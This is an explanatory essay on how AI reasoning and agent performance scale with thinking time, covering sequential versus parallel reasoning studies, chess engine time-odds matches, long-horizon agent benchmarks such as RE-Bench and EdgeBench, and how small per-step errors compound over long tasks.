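These results all concern the worst case. A type of problem may be inherently serial because of a few hard cases, even if a parallel method can handle nearly all the cases that come up in practice. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much easier to compute in parallel, although the game with the logic gates shows that this isn't always so. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits and call for more experiments on how serial real tasks are.

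On many problems harder than P, serial speed has no special advantage over parallel computing, because the number of possibilities grows too fast for either to help much. Suppose a company must accept or reject each of 60 projects, and the only way to find the best combination is to try all of the roughly 10¹⁸ possibilities. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more projects in the same time, and so could a million ordinary computers that each checked a share of the combinations.

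### One long attempt or many short ones?

Researchers have compared the two approaches by giving language models a fixed number of tokens to use either on one line of reasoning or on several separate attempts followed by a vote. Some published results favor the single line of reasoning, and others favor the separate attempts.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, tested five open models on two sets of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model made three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. The attempts were either parallel, meaning independent of each other, or sequential, meaning the model saw its earlier attempts and was told to review them, look for errors and continue.

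Sequential reasoning did better than parallel attempts in 43 of the 45 comparisons. Another was a tie, and parallel attempts did better by half a percentage point in the last. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME problems, where Qwen3-235B with six attempts solved 76.7% sequentially and 30% in parallel.

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so that gap is 23 problems against nine. In eight of the 30 AIME comparisons, sequential reasoning won by just one or two problems. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for some results. For GPT-OSS-120B with six attempts at the 2024 problems, the main comparison puts sequential reasoning ahead by 66.7% to 56.7%, but in a separate comparison of voting rules, no sequential score on the same test is above 56.7%. Sequential reasoning would probably still come out ahead overall if these figures were corrected, because it led by at least 16 percentage points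 on every AIME test with both Qwen models.

Running attempts in sequence takes longer than running them side by side, even when the total computation is the same. At 50 tokens a second, six attempts of 4,096 tokens each (24,576 in total) take about eight minutes in sequence and about 82 seconds side by side. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that this delay matters when an answer is urgent.

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. They tested three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, that had learned to reason from the output of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. The models solved school arithmetic problems, harder mathematics problems and the 2024 AIME set. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its reasoning, the researchers replaced it with the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

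On the arithmetic problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at almost 16,000 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues call this overthinking. When the same model spent 16,000 tokens on separate attempts and took the most common answer, its accuracy was about ten points higher than with normal reasoning and about 22 points higher than with one chain of reasoning forced to continue.

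Their explanation is that longer reasoning makes a model's answers more scattered. In a simplified version, answers are points on a line, spread around a centre that lies a distance d from the correct answer. The expected score is then proportional to

(1/√v) · exp(−d²/2v),

where v combines the spread of the answers with how much error the scoring tolerates. The score is highest when v = d². If the model's answers cluster tightly in the wrong place, some scatter makes it hit the right answer more often. More scatter than that makes it miss more often.

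The measurements fit this account. On the arithmetic problems, entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, rose twelvefold for the smallest model as its reasoning grew to about 6,100 tokens. Ghosal and colleagues infer that the early gain was largely an illusion produced by randomness. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because a model correcting real mistakes might also have given more varied answers for a while.

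### Why the experiments disagree

| | Experiment favouring sequential reasoning | Experiment favouring parallel attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five, with 20 billion parameters or more | Three, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
| Tasks | Competition mathematics, graduate-level science | School arithmetic, harder mathematics, competition mathematics |
| How reasoning continued | An instruction to review earlier work | The word "Wait", each time the model was about to stop |
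| Answer from the sequential version | A vote over the answers from every step | The last answer only |
| Length of each parallel attempt | At most 4,096 tokens | As long as the model chose |

The length of the attempts probably explains much of the conflict. The smallest model normally used 385 tokens on an arithmetic problem, so 16,000 tokens were enough for about 40 complete attempts. In the sequential version, it had to continue for about 40 times its usual length. A competition problem can easily take more than 4,096 tokens, and then every parallel attempt may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, while a sequential attempt can continue from where it stopped. The results for Qwen3-235B on the 2024 AIME problems fit this explanation. Its parallel score was 43.3% with three attempts and 40% with nine, while its sequential score rose from 60% to 80%.

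If that is right, both experiments are compatible with the theory. A problem needs a chain of a certain length, and extra attempts that are too short don't help. Once the chain is long enough, making the model continue no longer helps and may do harm.

The voting rules also matter. In Ghosal and colleagues' sequential version, a model that found the right answer but later switched to a wrong one got no credit. Sharma and Chopra took a vote over all the steps, which gave some protection against a late mistake, and they gave more weight to steps where the model was more confident. Rules that favoured later steps did better than rules that favoured early ones, which suggests that these models usually improved their answers when they reviewed them.

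Neither experiment tested a leading model of 2026. Artificial Analysis did test one, GPT-6 Astra, and found that it scored higher at maximum effort than at low effort. But that comparison doesn't show whether using the same number of tokens in parallel would have raised the score more.

More recent work also found limits to parallel attempts. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, ran four models on seven sets of questions, with up to 128 attempts per question and three ways of choosing the final answer. Most questions reached their best accuracy with few attempts, but the best number for a whole set was usually much larger because a minority of questions kept improving. In 78 of the 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method, more than half of the attempts were redundant for the average question.

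A majority vote can even lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two plausible answers. If each attempt is right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 attempts is right about 85% of the time, but if each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 15% of the time. Extra votes make the model's most likely answer more likely to win, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues found questions on which accuracy fell as the number of attempts rose.

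A system can combine the two methods by developing several lines of reasoning, dropping the weak ones and continuing from the best. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) conclude in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that the best mix depends on the model's ability, the task's difficulty and the available computation. Parallel attempts may be most useful at the start of planning. When Sharma and Chopra had a model write jokes, independent attempts covered a wider range of ideas than successive revisions, which used a richer vocabulary.

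### Can many people with minutes replace one with hours?

The research organisation Ought studied the human version of this question under the name factored cognition. This method breaks a large problem into small questions, gives each to a person who sees little of the rest, and combines their answers. If it worked for every problem, many people working for a few minutes each could replace an expert working for a week.

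In Ought's relay experiments, each participant had ten minutes to work on a problem and then left notes for the next person. Participants spent some of the later turns tidying the notes and setting out clear next steps, and some problems seem to have been too hard to solve in ten-minute turns.

People in a relay work one after another, so a relay saves no time through parallel work. It tests whether a long line of thought can continue when it is passed from person to person, and each handover can take a lot of time. Suppose each participant has ten minutes and spends six reading the notes and one adding to them. That leaves three minutes for new thinking, so it takes 40 people and nearly seven hours to match two hours of one person working uninterrupted. If the notes grow until they take ten minutes to read, progress stops. Better notes reduce the time lost, but somebody has to spend time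 writing them.

Each copy of an AI could skip much of the reading if it started with the memory state of the one before, but it would still have to wait for the previous copy to finish. Whether a single AI can keep track of a long line of thought is a separate question.

### Which planning tasks are serial?

Much of the work in planning is easy to split among many workers. Ten people can gather facts, list options or check separate parts of a finished plan much faster than one. A thousand copies of an AI can also test a plan against a thousand possible scenarios at once, although each copy must work through its own scenario from beginning to end.

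Planning must be done one step after another when one decision changes the next. If a hospital is moving to a new building while still treating patients, separate teams can list each ward's equipment and measure the new rooms, but the order of the moves is harder to divide among them. If surgery moves first, intensive care must follow within hours, which ties up the ambulances and delays the maternity ward, and that may be a reason not to move surgery first. A planner has to work through all the consequences of an order before knowing whether to change its first move. A faster thinker can revise the plan more times before the moving date, while extra planners help mainly by trying different starting points.

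Finding the best possible timetable for the move may take exponential time, in which case neither a faster planner nor more planners would help much. But the hospital can settle for a good timetable, and several planners working separately may find one as quickly as a single fast planner.

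## How much better do decisions and work get as thinking time grows?

More thinking time usually improves results, but the gain depends more on the proportional increase in time than on the number of hours added. Going from one hour to two may help about as much as going from ten to twenty. Eventually even doubling the time barely helps, either because the task leaves little room for improvement or because the thinker has reached the limit of its ability.

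### How chess players measure strength

Chess players compete against a clock and have ratings, so chess shows more clearly than most activities how strength depends on time. The usual rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's average score from the difference between two ratings. A win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

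E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equal players each score 50%. A player who is 400 points ahead scores 91%.

Suppose every doubling of thinking time is worth 50 points. A player with twice the opponent's time would then score 57%, and one with four times as much would score 64%. Ten doublings multiply the time by 1,024 and add 500 points, for a score of 95%. A mind that thinks roughly a thousand times faster than an equally skilled opponent would therefore win almost every match. But this assumes that the tenth doubling helps as much as the first.

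### What a doubling is worth to a chess engine

*The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reports that chess engines, which choose moves by searching through possible continuations, gain 30 to 60 rating points for each doubling of hardware. For an engine running on one processor, doubling the speed has about the same effect as doubling the thinking time. Later tests found a much wider range of gains, mainly because the gain depends on how much time the engine already has.

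In October 2016, Andreas Strangmüller ran 3,000-game matches between copies of the chess engine Komodo 9.3, always giving one copy twice as much time as the other. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the results. The times below are for a whole game, and each side also got a little extra time per move.

| Seconds per game | Gain in rating points | Wins for the slower copy | Draws | Losses |
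|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 144 | 45% | 49% | 6% |
| 40 against 20 | 133 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
| 80 against 40 | 112 | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| 160 against 80 | 101 | 33% | 63% | 4% |
| 320 against 160 | 93 | 30% | 65% | 4% |
| 640 against 320 | 73 | 25% | 70% | 4% |
| 1,280 against 640 | 59 | 22% | 73% | 5% |
| 2,560 against 1,280 | 51 | 19% | 77% | 4% |

The eight gains add up to 766 points, far more than the 400 that eight steps of 50 would give. But the last doubling added only about a third as much as the first. The copy with less time hardly ever won at any speed, but as the games got longer, it drew more of those it would have lost at a faster pace.

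Stronger engines tend to gain less from extra thinking time. In rebel13.nl's *time odds matches*, an October 2021 experiment, eleven engines played copies of themselves that had half as much time. The games averaged between one and sixteen seconds per move. Five of the engines show the pattern.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 2 s against 1 s | 4 s against 2 s | 8 s against 4 s | 16 s against 8 s | Draws at the longest times |
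|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3,700 | 38 | 35 | 15 | 24 | 89% |
| Dragon 2.5 | 3,650 | 52 | 43 | 35 | 24 | 92% |
| Stockfish 11 | 3,500 | 88 | 81 | 74 | 54 | 76% |
| Clover 2.4 | 3,200 | 112 | 98 | 87 | 64 | 69% |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2,700 | 121 | 114 | 124 | 112 | 44% |

Fruit 2.1 gained more than 110 points at every step, while Stockfish 14 never gained as many as 40. A weaker engine still makes many mistakes that a longer search can find. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, though, and small differences, such as the one between 15 and 24, may be due to chance.

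The experiment also tested whether the gains from separate doublings can be added together. For Stockfish 14, they add up to 112 points. When one copy had sixteen times as much time as the other, it scored 66.8%, which corresponds to about 121 points. For Dragon 2.5, the separate gains add up to 154 points, while the direct match showed a gain of 185. Adding the gains therefore gives a fair but slightly low estimate of the total for these engines.

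### Where the gain runs out

Strangmüller's results prompted a long discussion among chess programmers, titled *Doubling of time control*. One participant fitted a curve with a ceiling to the data. The curve predicted that the next four doublings would add 33, 20, 11 and 7 points. Komodo had already gained 766 points over its ten-second version, and the curve predicted that it would never gain more than about 863, however long it was given.

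If the curve is right, a player that starts with 2,560 seconds can gain fewer than 100 points, however much faster it thinks. It would score at most about 64% against an opponent that kept to 2,560 seconds. A constant gain of 50 points per doubling would give 95% for a thousandfold advantage. The exact ceiling is doubtful, because the participant estimated it separately from each of the eight matches and took the average. A version without that adjustment overestimated the total after eight doublings by 195 points.

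Another participant, Dann Corbit, argued in *Doubling of time control* that the shrinking gains reveal a flaw in the rating system. He said that an engine that thinks for an hour chooses a much better move than one that thinks for a second, and that the extra draws probably just mean both sides are playing more carefully. His point about the moves is compatible with the ceiling, because better moves can't change many results if both players already avoid nearly every losing mistake.

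Correspondence chess comes closer to giving players all the time they want. They typically have several days per move and may use engines. Most games between strong players end in draws, although some players still lose in the qualifying rounds of the world championship. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of thinking can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

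The ceiling also depends on how the test is set up. Kai Laskos had suggested in the exchange that doubling Komodo's time would stop helping once the engine reached a rating of 3,700 to 3,800. In 2020 he withdrew such general claims, because the gain depends on the opening positions, the opponents and how the rating system treats draws. Games that start from an uneven position produce more wins and losses, so extra time can matter more. Laskos also thought that a perfect player could have a lower rating than some imperfect ones, because it might accept a draw against a weak opponent whom a trickier, imperfect player would have beaten.

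### Trading time for pieces

In *13 years of computer chess*, a discussion on the same forum, one tester gave a copy of Komodo 9.1 six times as much time as its opponent but started it two pawns down. Over 500 very fast games, the handicapped copy finished 21 rating points behind, a score of 47%. At that speed, the extra time was worth almost exactly two pawns.

The tester put the pawn handicap at about 450 rating points when Komodo played itself, but closer to 350 against a different engine. A sixfold increase in time is about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling was worth roughly 170 points in self-play. That is more than any doubling was worth in Strangmüller's matches, but these games were even faster, with only three seconds for the side with less time.

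A similar test could measure what extra time is worth to a person. Suppose an engine plays nearly as well with five minutes as with two hours. If a grandmaster needs an extra knight to play it evenly when both have five minutes, but only an extra pawn when both have two hours, the grandmaster's extra time is worth the difference between a knight and a pawn. Handicap matches between people are much older than computers. ChessBase's *Komodo 9 odds matches against GMs* describes how Paul Morphy, the best player of his day, played a leading American player without one of his own knights and still won decisively.

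Results from chess engines may not predict how people would do, because a program and a person who are about equally strong in slow games can lose different amounts of strength when they have to hurry. In *Why there is no interest in Computer with odds Vs Humans match?*, a forum participant guessed that Komodo could start a knight down against Chessmaster 9000, an old program, and still have an even match at some fairly fast time control. The participant had compared programs of roughly Chessmaster's strength with the world's top twenty players at slow chess, but added that this didn't mean Komodo could give a knight to the world's number 20 at the same fast time control.

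Better thinking can also make up for less thinking. According to ChessBase, the program Socrates II won a computer chess championship in 1993 on an ordinary desktop processor. One of the programs it beat, Cray Blitz, ran on a far more powerful supercomputer.

### People and AI agents on the same research tasks

A chess engine can work out the consequences of a move from the game's exact rules alone, but programmers and researchers often have to run something to learn whether an idea works. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how people and AI agents improved with time on this kind of work. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a code editor, and carry out a task over many steps.

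The researchers prepared seven machine-learning engineering tasks, such as making a small program run faster on an AI chip. Everyone started with a working solution, one to six H100 chips and a way to check their score as they worked. Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. Four-fifths of the attempts scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat the researchers' own strong solutions. The agents used o1-preview or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024.

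| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as much as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, over several attempts | The experts scored twice as much as the best agent |

The experts started slowly but gained much more from extra time. Their average score was a quarter of the agents' at two hours and slightly higher than the agents' at eight. If the agents' scores did not drop over that period, the experts' average must have risen more than fourfold.

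Wijk and colleagues found that the agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. Most of these scored close to zero, but a few were excellent. When speeding up the small program, both models found solutions that beat those of all nine experts who tried. Speed helped the agents reach good ideas early, but in 2024 they were worse than people at building on those ideas for a whole day.

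### What "32 hours" meant

The experiment's 32-hour scores come from separate, shorter attempts, from which the researchers kept the best score. This method is called best-of-k, where k is the number of attempts. For people, the 32-hour score was the best among four experts who each worked for eight hours. For an agent, it could be the best of sixteen two-hour runs, each started from scratch.

Pooling can raise the score a great deal without improving any single attempt. If an agent has a 10% chance of a breakthrough in each two-hour run, its chance of at least one in sixteen runs is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%, even though no run includes more than two hours of thinking. Pooling also needs a reliable way to recognise the best attempt. The participants in this experiment could check their scores, but a company that draws up sixteen plans to enter a new market can't see which one would have succeeded.

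The 32-hour comparison therefore measures what people and agents can do with several parallel attempts, and is little evidence of how far one person or agent could get with four times as long. The eight-hour results are better evidence about the experts because each of those attempts was continuous. These tasks also had clearer goals and quicker feedback than most real research, as Wijk and colleagues acknowledge.

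### Did the agents have enough time?

Joel Becker, one of the researchers behind the experiment, later argued that many tests underestimate AI agents by giving them too little time or computation. The agents' scores on the seven research tasks rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Becker and a co-author (2026) recall in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* that they had expected the scores to level off quickly.

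Becker and his co-author note in a footnote to their essay that a single attempt typically leveled off over time, even on a logarithmic time scale, and that only the pooled score kept rising. They regard this as a minor difference, because a simple program could run many short attempts one after another and submit the best. That is true where the agent can see its score, but it doesn't show that longer thinking would have improved any one attempt.

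Several tests tightly limit the time or money agents can use. On PaperBench, agents try to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers. Human researchers scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. On WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning problems, agents spent at most a few dollars per run on work that might take a person several hours and cost hundreds of dollars.

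Agents don't always use all the time they're given. PostTrainBench gives agents ten hours to improve a language model, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's programming models stopped after two to four hours on average. Longer runs tended to score higher, perhaps because the extra hours helped or because more capable agents keep working for longer. To find out, someone would have to make the same agent continue and compare the results.

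Becker and his co-author define an adequate budget as one that lets an agent continue until its score stops improving or, where cost matters, until it has cost more than a person would. They expect the most benefit for large software projects that divide into parts and for experiments that reward trying many cheap options. They say it is still unclear which tasks gain nothing from more tokens.

### Twelve hours on one task

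*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026, gave agents much longer. The research group ByteDance Seed collected 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, office work, mathematics and games. The tasks would take an expert an estimated 57 hours on average, and 320 at most. Five models made three twelve-hour attempts at each task. The agents could run their own tests at any time. They could also submit their work to a hidden grader, which returned a score or comments.

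The paper plots the best score so far against time, averages it over all the tasks and fits a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β).

Here, t is the time since the start, S_max is the score's ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the score reaches half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply the score rises. With time on a logarithmic scale, the curve looks like a stretched S. It rises slowly at first, then almost in a straight line, and then flattens.

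| Model | Score after 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain from 2 to 4 hours | Gain from 4 to 8 hours | Gain from 6 to 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 6.7 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 5.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

GLM-5.1 gained about the same from each doubling of time, so it was still on the straight part of its curve. The other four models' gains were already shrinking. A curve with a ceiling of 54.3, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a β of 1.06 matches all six published scores for Opus 4.8, from two hours to twelve, to within 0.3 points. If the model stayed on that curve, another twelve hours would add only about 1.5 points.

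In longer experiments, ByteDance Seed ran 80 of the tasks for 28 hours and 18 of them for 72 hours, and the same type of curve still fitted closely. When the researchers fitted it to the first six and a half hours of the main experiment, it predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point.

Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well as this formula, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the close fit doesn't prove that this exact formula is right. A straight line on the logarithmic scale was clearly worse, at 0.72. The results are therefore good evidence that the average gain shrinks over long periods, but they can't establish where the ceiling is. *EdgeBench* describes S_max as the limit for the range of times studied, so a much longer run might exceed it.

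The plotted score also could never fall, because if an agent made its work worse late on, the curve still showed the earlier, better result. This is fair when someone can save the best version and recognise it, but a person who talks themselves out of a good decision may not be able to go back to it.

### How progress looks in a single run

The curve is smooth only on average. On many individual tasks, the score stayed flat for hours and then jumped. In one run, GPT-5.5 tried to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. It made 224 submissions in twelve hours, but only 27 raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point.

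The agent's first valid submission scored 42.8. It then stabilised its method and broke the remaining errors into smaller problems, which raised the score to 52.3. Around the fifth hour, feedback showed that its estimates of how the two black holes moved were the largest remaining weakness. The agent concentrated on those and raised that part of the score from 64 to 89 in about an hour. It spent the last hours repairing smaller errors and finished with a total of 67.0.

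In this run, time helped partly because the agent kept learning what was wrong. ByteDance Seed tested this more generally by giving Opus 4.8 twelve hours on 17 tasks, either as one continuous run or as six separate two-hour runs. The continuous runs scored 43.0, while the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Luck from repeated attempts can't explain the 6.9-point difference, because the separate runs had the same total time. The result suggests that agents had become better at using a long attempt since 2024, though the two experiments used different tasks.

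Newer models also improved faster. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which all the models made similar first attempts, then measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain was about eight times as large for GPT-5.5 (released April 2026) as for GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). Across the leading models, it doubled roughly every three months, so a curve for today's model may be out of date within a year.

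All these times include waiting for programs to run and for the grader to reply, and a model that wrote faster would still have to wait just as long. For a one-off decision, such as whether to merge two companies, the model would also have no grader to learn from.

### More thinking about programming problems

Competitive programming gives a clearer measure of thinking, because researchers can count the tokens a model writes. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used 456 difficult contest problems in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. Their model wrote increasingly long solutions during training, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of their average length.

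Each point on that line comes from a later stage of training than the one before, when the model had learned both to write more and to solve problems better. The line therefore can't show how much one model would gain from more time alone. Training the model to check other solutions before it practised writing its own gave higher accuracy for the same number of tokens. In one comparison, both versions wrote about 70,000 tokens per problem, but the version trained to check solutions first solved about 38% of the problems and the other solved 33%.

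Zhang and colleagues also let an already trained model use more tokens, without training it further. The model wrote a program, checked it eight times and, if any check found a fault, used one of the criticisms to revise it. It could repeat this for up to sixteen rounds. They then ran up to sixteen of these write-and-revise sequences in parallel.

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
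|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60,000 | 34% |
| Repeated revision | 160,000 | 49% |
| Repeated revision | 500,000 | 55% |
| Sixteen chains of repeated revision | 7.6 million | 61% |

Returns fell quickly, though these figures are approximate. Accuracy rose by about eleven percentage points per doubling between 60,000 and 160,000 tokens, but by less than four points per doubling from there to 500,000, where repeated revision stopped helping. The other chains added only about one and a half points per doubling. With 160,000 tokens, separate attempts without revision solved 45% of the problems, so building on earlier work was more efficient here too.

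The model was limited partly because it didn't always recognise a correct program. In a test of an earlier version, the model wrote at least one correct program in eight separate attempts for about 54% of the problems, but after checking each program eight times, it picked a correct one for only 48%. A model with better judgement would have gained more from extra time. A planner could likewise think of an excellent plan and then reject it.

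### Why equal gains need more and more time

Chess engines, research agents and programming models all show diminishing returns to extra hours or tokens. A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose a test contains 70 problems. Ten take one hour to solve, ten take two hours, ten take four, and so on up to 64 hours. A solver that spends its full time on every problem in parallel solves ten after one hour and ten more each time its time doubles. The second group takes one more hour, while the last takes 32 more. After 64 hours it has solved all 70, so more time can't improve its score.

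The *EdgeBench* paper offers a more detailed explanation. It treats a task as a network of small achievements, some of which make others easier to reach. Once an agent has a program that runs, for instance, it can start to look for errors. If x is the share of the total that the agent has already achieved, the model assumes that

dx / d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x).

The left side is how quickly x grows as time is multiplied. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on (x is small), and slow near the end because little work remains (1 − x is small). With β = 1, an agent that has finished half the work gains at a rate of 0.25, while one that has finished 90% gains at a rate of 0.09. Solving the equation gives the log-sigmoid curve.

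The explanation depends on several assumptions, most importantly that each step up in difficulty multiplies the work the agent has to search through. This is why multiplying the time matters more than adding hours. According to the paper, the formula can fail when a task has a strong bottleneck. If a project can't proceed without one difficult proof, the score may stay flat for a long time and then jump when someone finds it.

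Some limits on what extra time can add come from the task. Two chess players who make no serious mistakes will usually draw, and a student who has answered every exam question correctly can't earn more marks by staying longer. Other limits come from the thinker. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 31.0 after twelve hours on the *EdgeBench* tasks, eight points below Opus 4.8's score after two. The last doubling of its time added only two points. Even if each further doubling had added as much, it would have needed four more, or 192 hours in total, to match Opus 4.8's two-hour score.

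### Why a model's curve is not a person's curve

A curve of one model's scores over time can't show how well a person would do with the same time. In Wijk and colleagues' experiment, the agents scored four times as high as the experts at two hours, but the experts led at eight, which the agents' curve alone could not have shown. *EdgeBench* includes estimates of how long experts need for each task, but not of how their scores would rise from hour to hour.

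Grace suggested that human thinking may benefit much more from extra capacity than a chess engine does. Her very rough calculation gives about 300 rating points for each doubling of brain size, compared with 30 to 60 for each doubling of an engine's hardware. People with larger brains tend to score slightly higher on intelligence tests, with a correlation of about one-third. Doubling brain size would be an increase of about seven standard deviations, which would imply a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. She converted this gain into chess rating points using an estimate she called unjustified.

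Her figure is weak evidence about thinking time, because a bigger brain might have better ideas, while more time gives the same brain more chances to find them. The calculation also extrapolates from a small difference between people to a brain twice the normal size, far beyond the observed range. But it shows why chess engines' modest gains may be a poor guide to what a human-like mind could do.

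How much an AI gains from thinking faster could depend heavily on how much its work improves with time. Suppose a person and an AI both score 40 on a task after an hour, and each doubling of time adds eight points for the person and two for the AI. After eight hours, or three doublings, the person scores 64 and the AI 46. If the AI thought 16 times faster, it would do 128 hours of thinking in those eight hours and score 54, still ten points behind the person. If it also gained eight points per doubling, it would score 96, provided the gains did not shrink.

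The claim about a human-level AI concerns this last case, because such an AI thinks about as well as a person at each step. The most relevant evidence would be how people improve over very long periods on one problem, but the experts' attempts lasted only eight hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years works 80,000 hours in total. An AI thinking 1,000 times as fast as a person would do that much thinking in a little over three days, and after that there would be no people to compare it with.

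## Can an AI stay on one problem for days without losing the thread?

An AI doesn't get tired, but it can still lose track of what it is doing. Working 24 hours a day gives it about 5.6 times a person's hours over a week, but the extra time helps only if later work builds on earlier work. ByteDance Seed's agents worked on single tasks for up to 72 hours, but they had feedback from a grader. An agent without one may forget why it made a decision, or build the rest of a plan on an early mistake.

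### What people lose and gain over a long day

People who watch a screen for rare signals usually start to miss more of them within about half an hour. Over a longer day, people tire, work more slowly and make more mistakes. Suppose a human planner fixes ten faults in a plan during each of the first six hours, and after that introduces as many faults as they fix. The plan is then no better after twelve hours than after six. A machine that kept up the early pace for 24 hours would fix 240 faults, compared with the person's net 60, if there were that many to find.

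Stopping work also has benefits, which an AI working alone may miss. Someone who returns to a draft after a night's sleep often notices a mistake they had missed several times. Interruptions from colleagues can also help. Gwern points out in *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* that researchers constantly explain and defend their work to one another. Without those conversations, a researcher can easily waste a month on the wrong approach or reinvent something standard in another field.

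### How an agent forgets

A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. If the context holds a million tokens, a model writing 50 tokens a second fills it in about five and a half hours and would write enough to fill it 30 times in a week. A faster model reaches the limit sooner: at 750 tokens a second, it takes 22 minutes. Search results and program output also take up room.

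An agent can get round the limit by summarising its work and continuing from the summary, but each summary leaves something out. When planning a hospital's move, an agent might record that the maternity ward moves last but not that this is because the ambulances are busy until then. If more ambulances become available, the agent won't know to reconsider the order. Even small losses add up. If each summary has a 98% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact has about a 55% chance (0.98³⁰) of surviving 30 summaries.

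The agent can instead save important facts in a file that it never rewrites, but it then has to look in the file at the right times. People depend on notes too, but after a week on a project, they also remember a good deal that they never wrote down.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing the task (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

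| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula. If p is the accuracy per step, the number of steps an agent can complete with success rate s is

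H = ln(s) / ln(p).

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step test score, but it makes the longest manageable task ten times longer. Progress therefore looks slow to anyone who tests models only on short questions, which is the "illusion" in the title.

The formula assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and then fixes nine out of ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right the first time. So part of an AI's extra time may be better spent on checking its work than on taking new steps. The formula also assumes that each step is as reliable as the last, an assumption that Sinha and colleagues tested.

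### A long task that needs no planning

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or made a slip while carrying the plan out. Sinha and colleagues isolated the slips by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

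Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If it had been 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would not have dropped below 50% until turn 69. Larger models went many more turns without a mistake than smaller ones, although the smaller ones also knew how to do each step.

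Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. The text was getting longer, which makes language models less reliable, but the models' earlier mistakes could also have been causing new ones. To separate these causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

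When the record contained no errors, the largest models (more than 200 billion parameters) were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Despite their size, their accuracy dropped as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. People, by contrast, usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

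The researchers also looked for this pattern in records of failed runs on three more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled it. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These judgements are subjective, so the artificial task is useful even though it is very unlike real work.

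### What thinking changes

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success at a task, and that may have weakened their tendency to continue the text as it stands. The system also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn more or less afresh.

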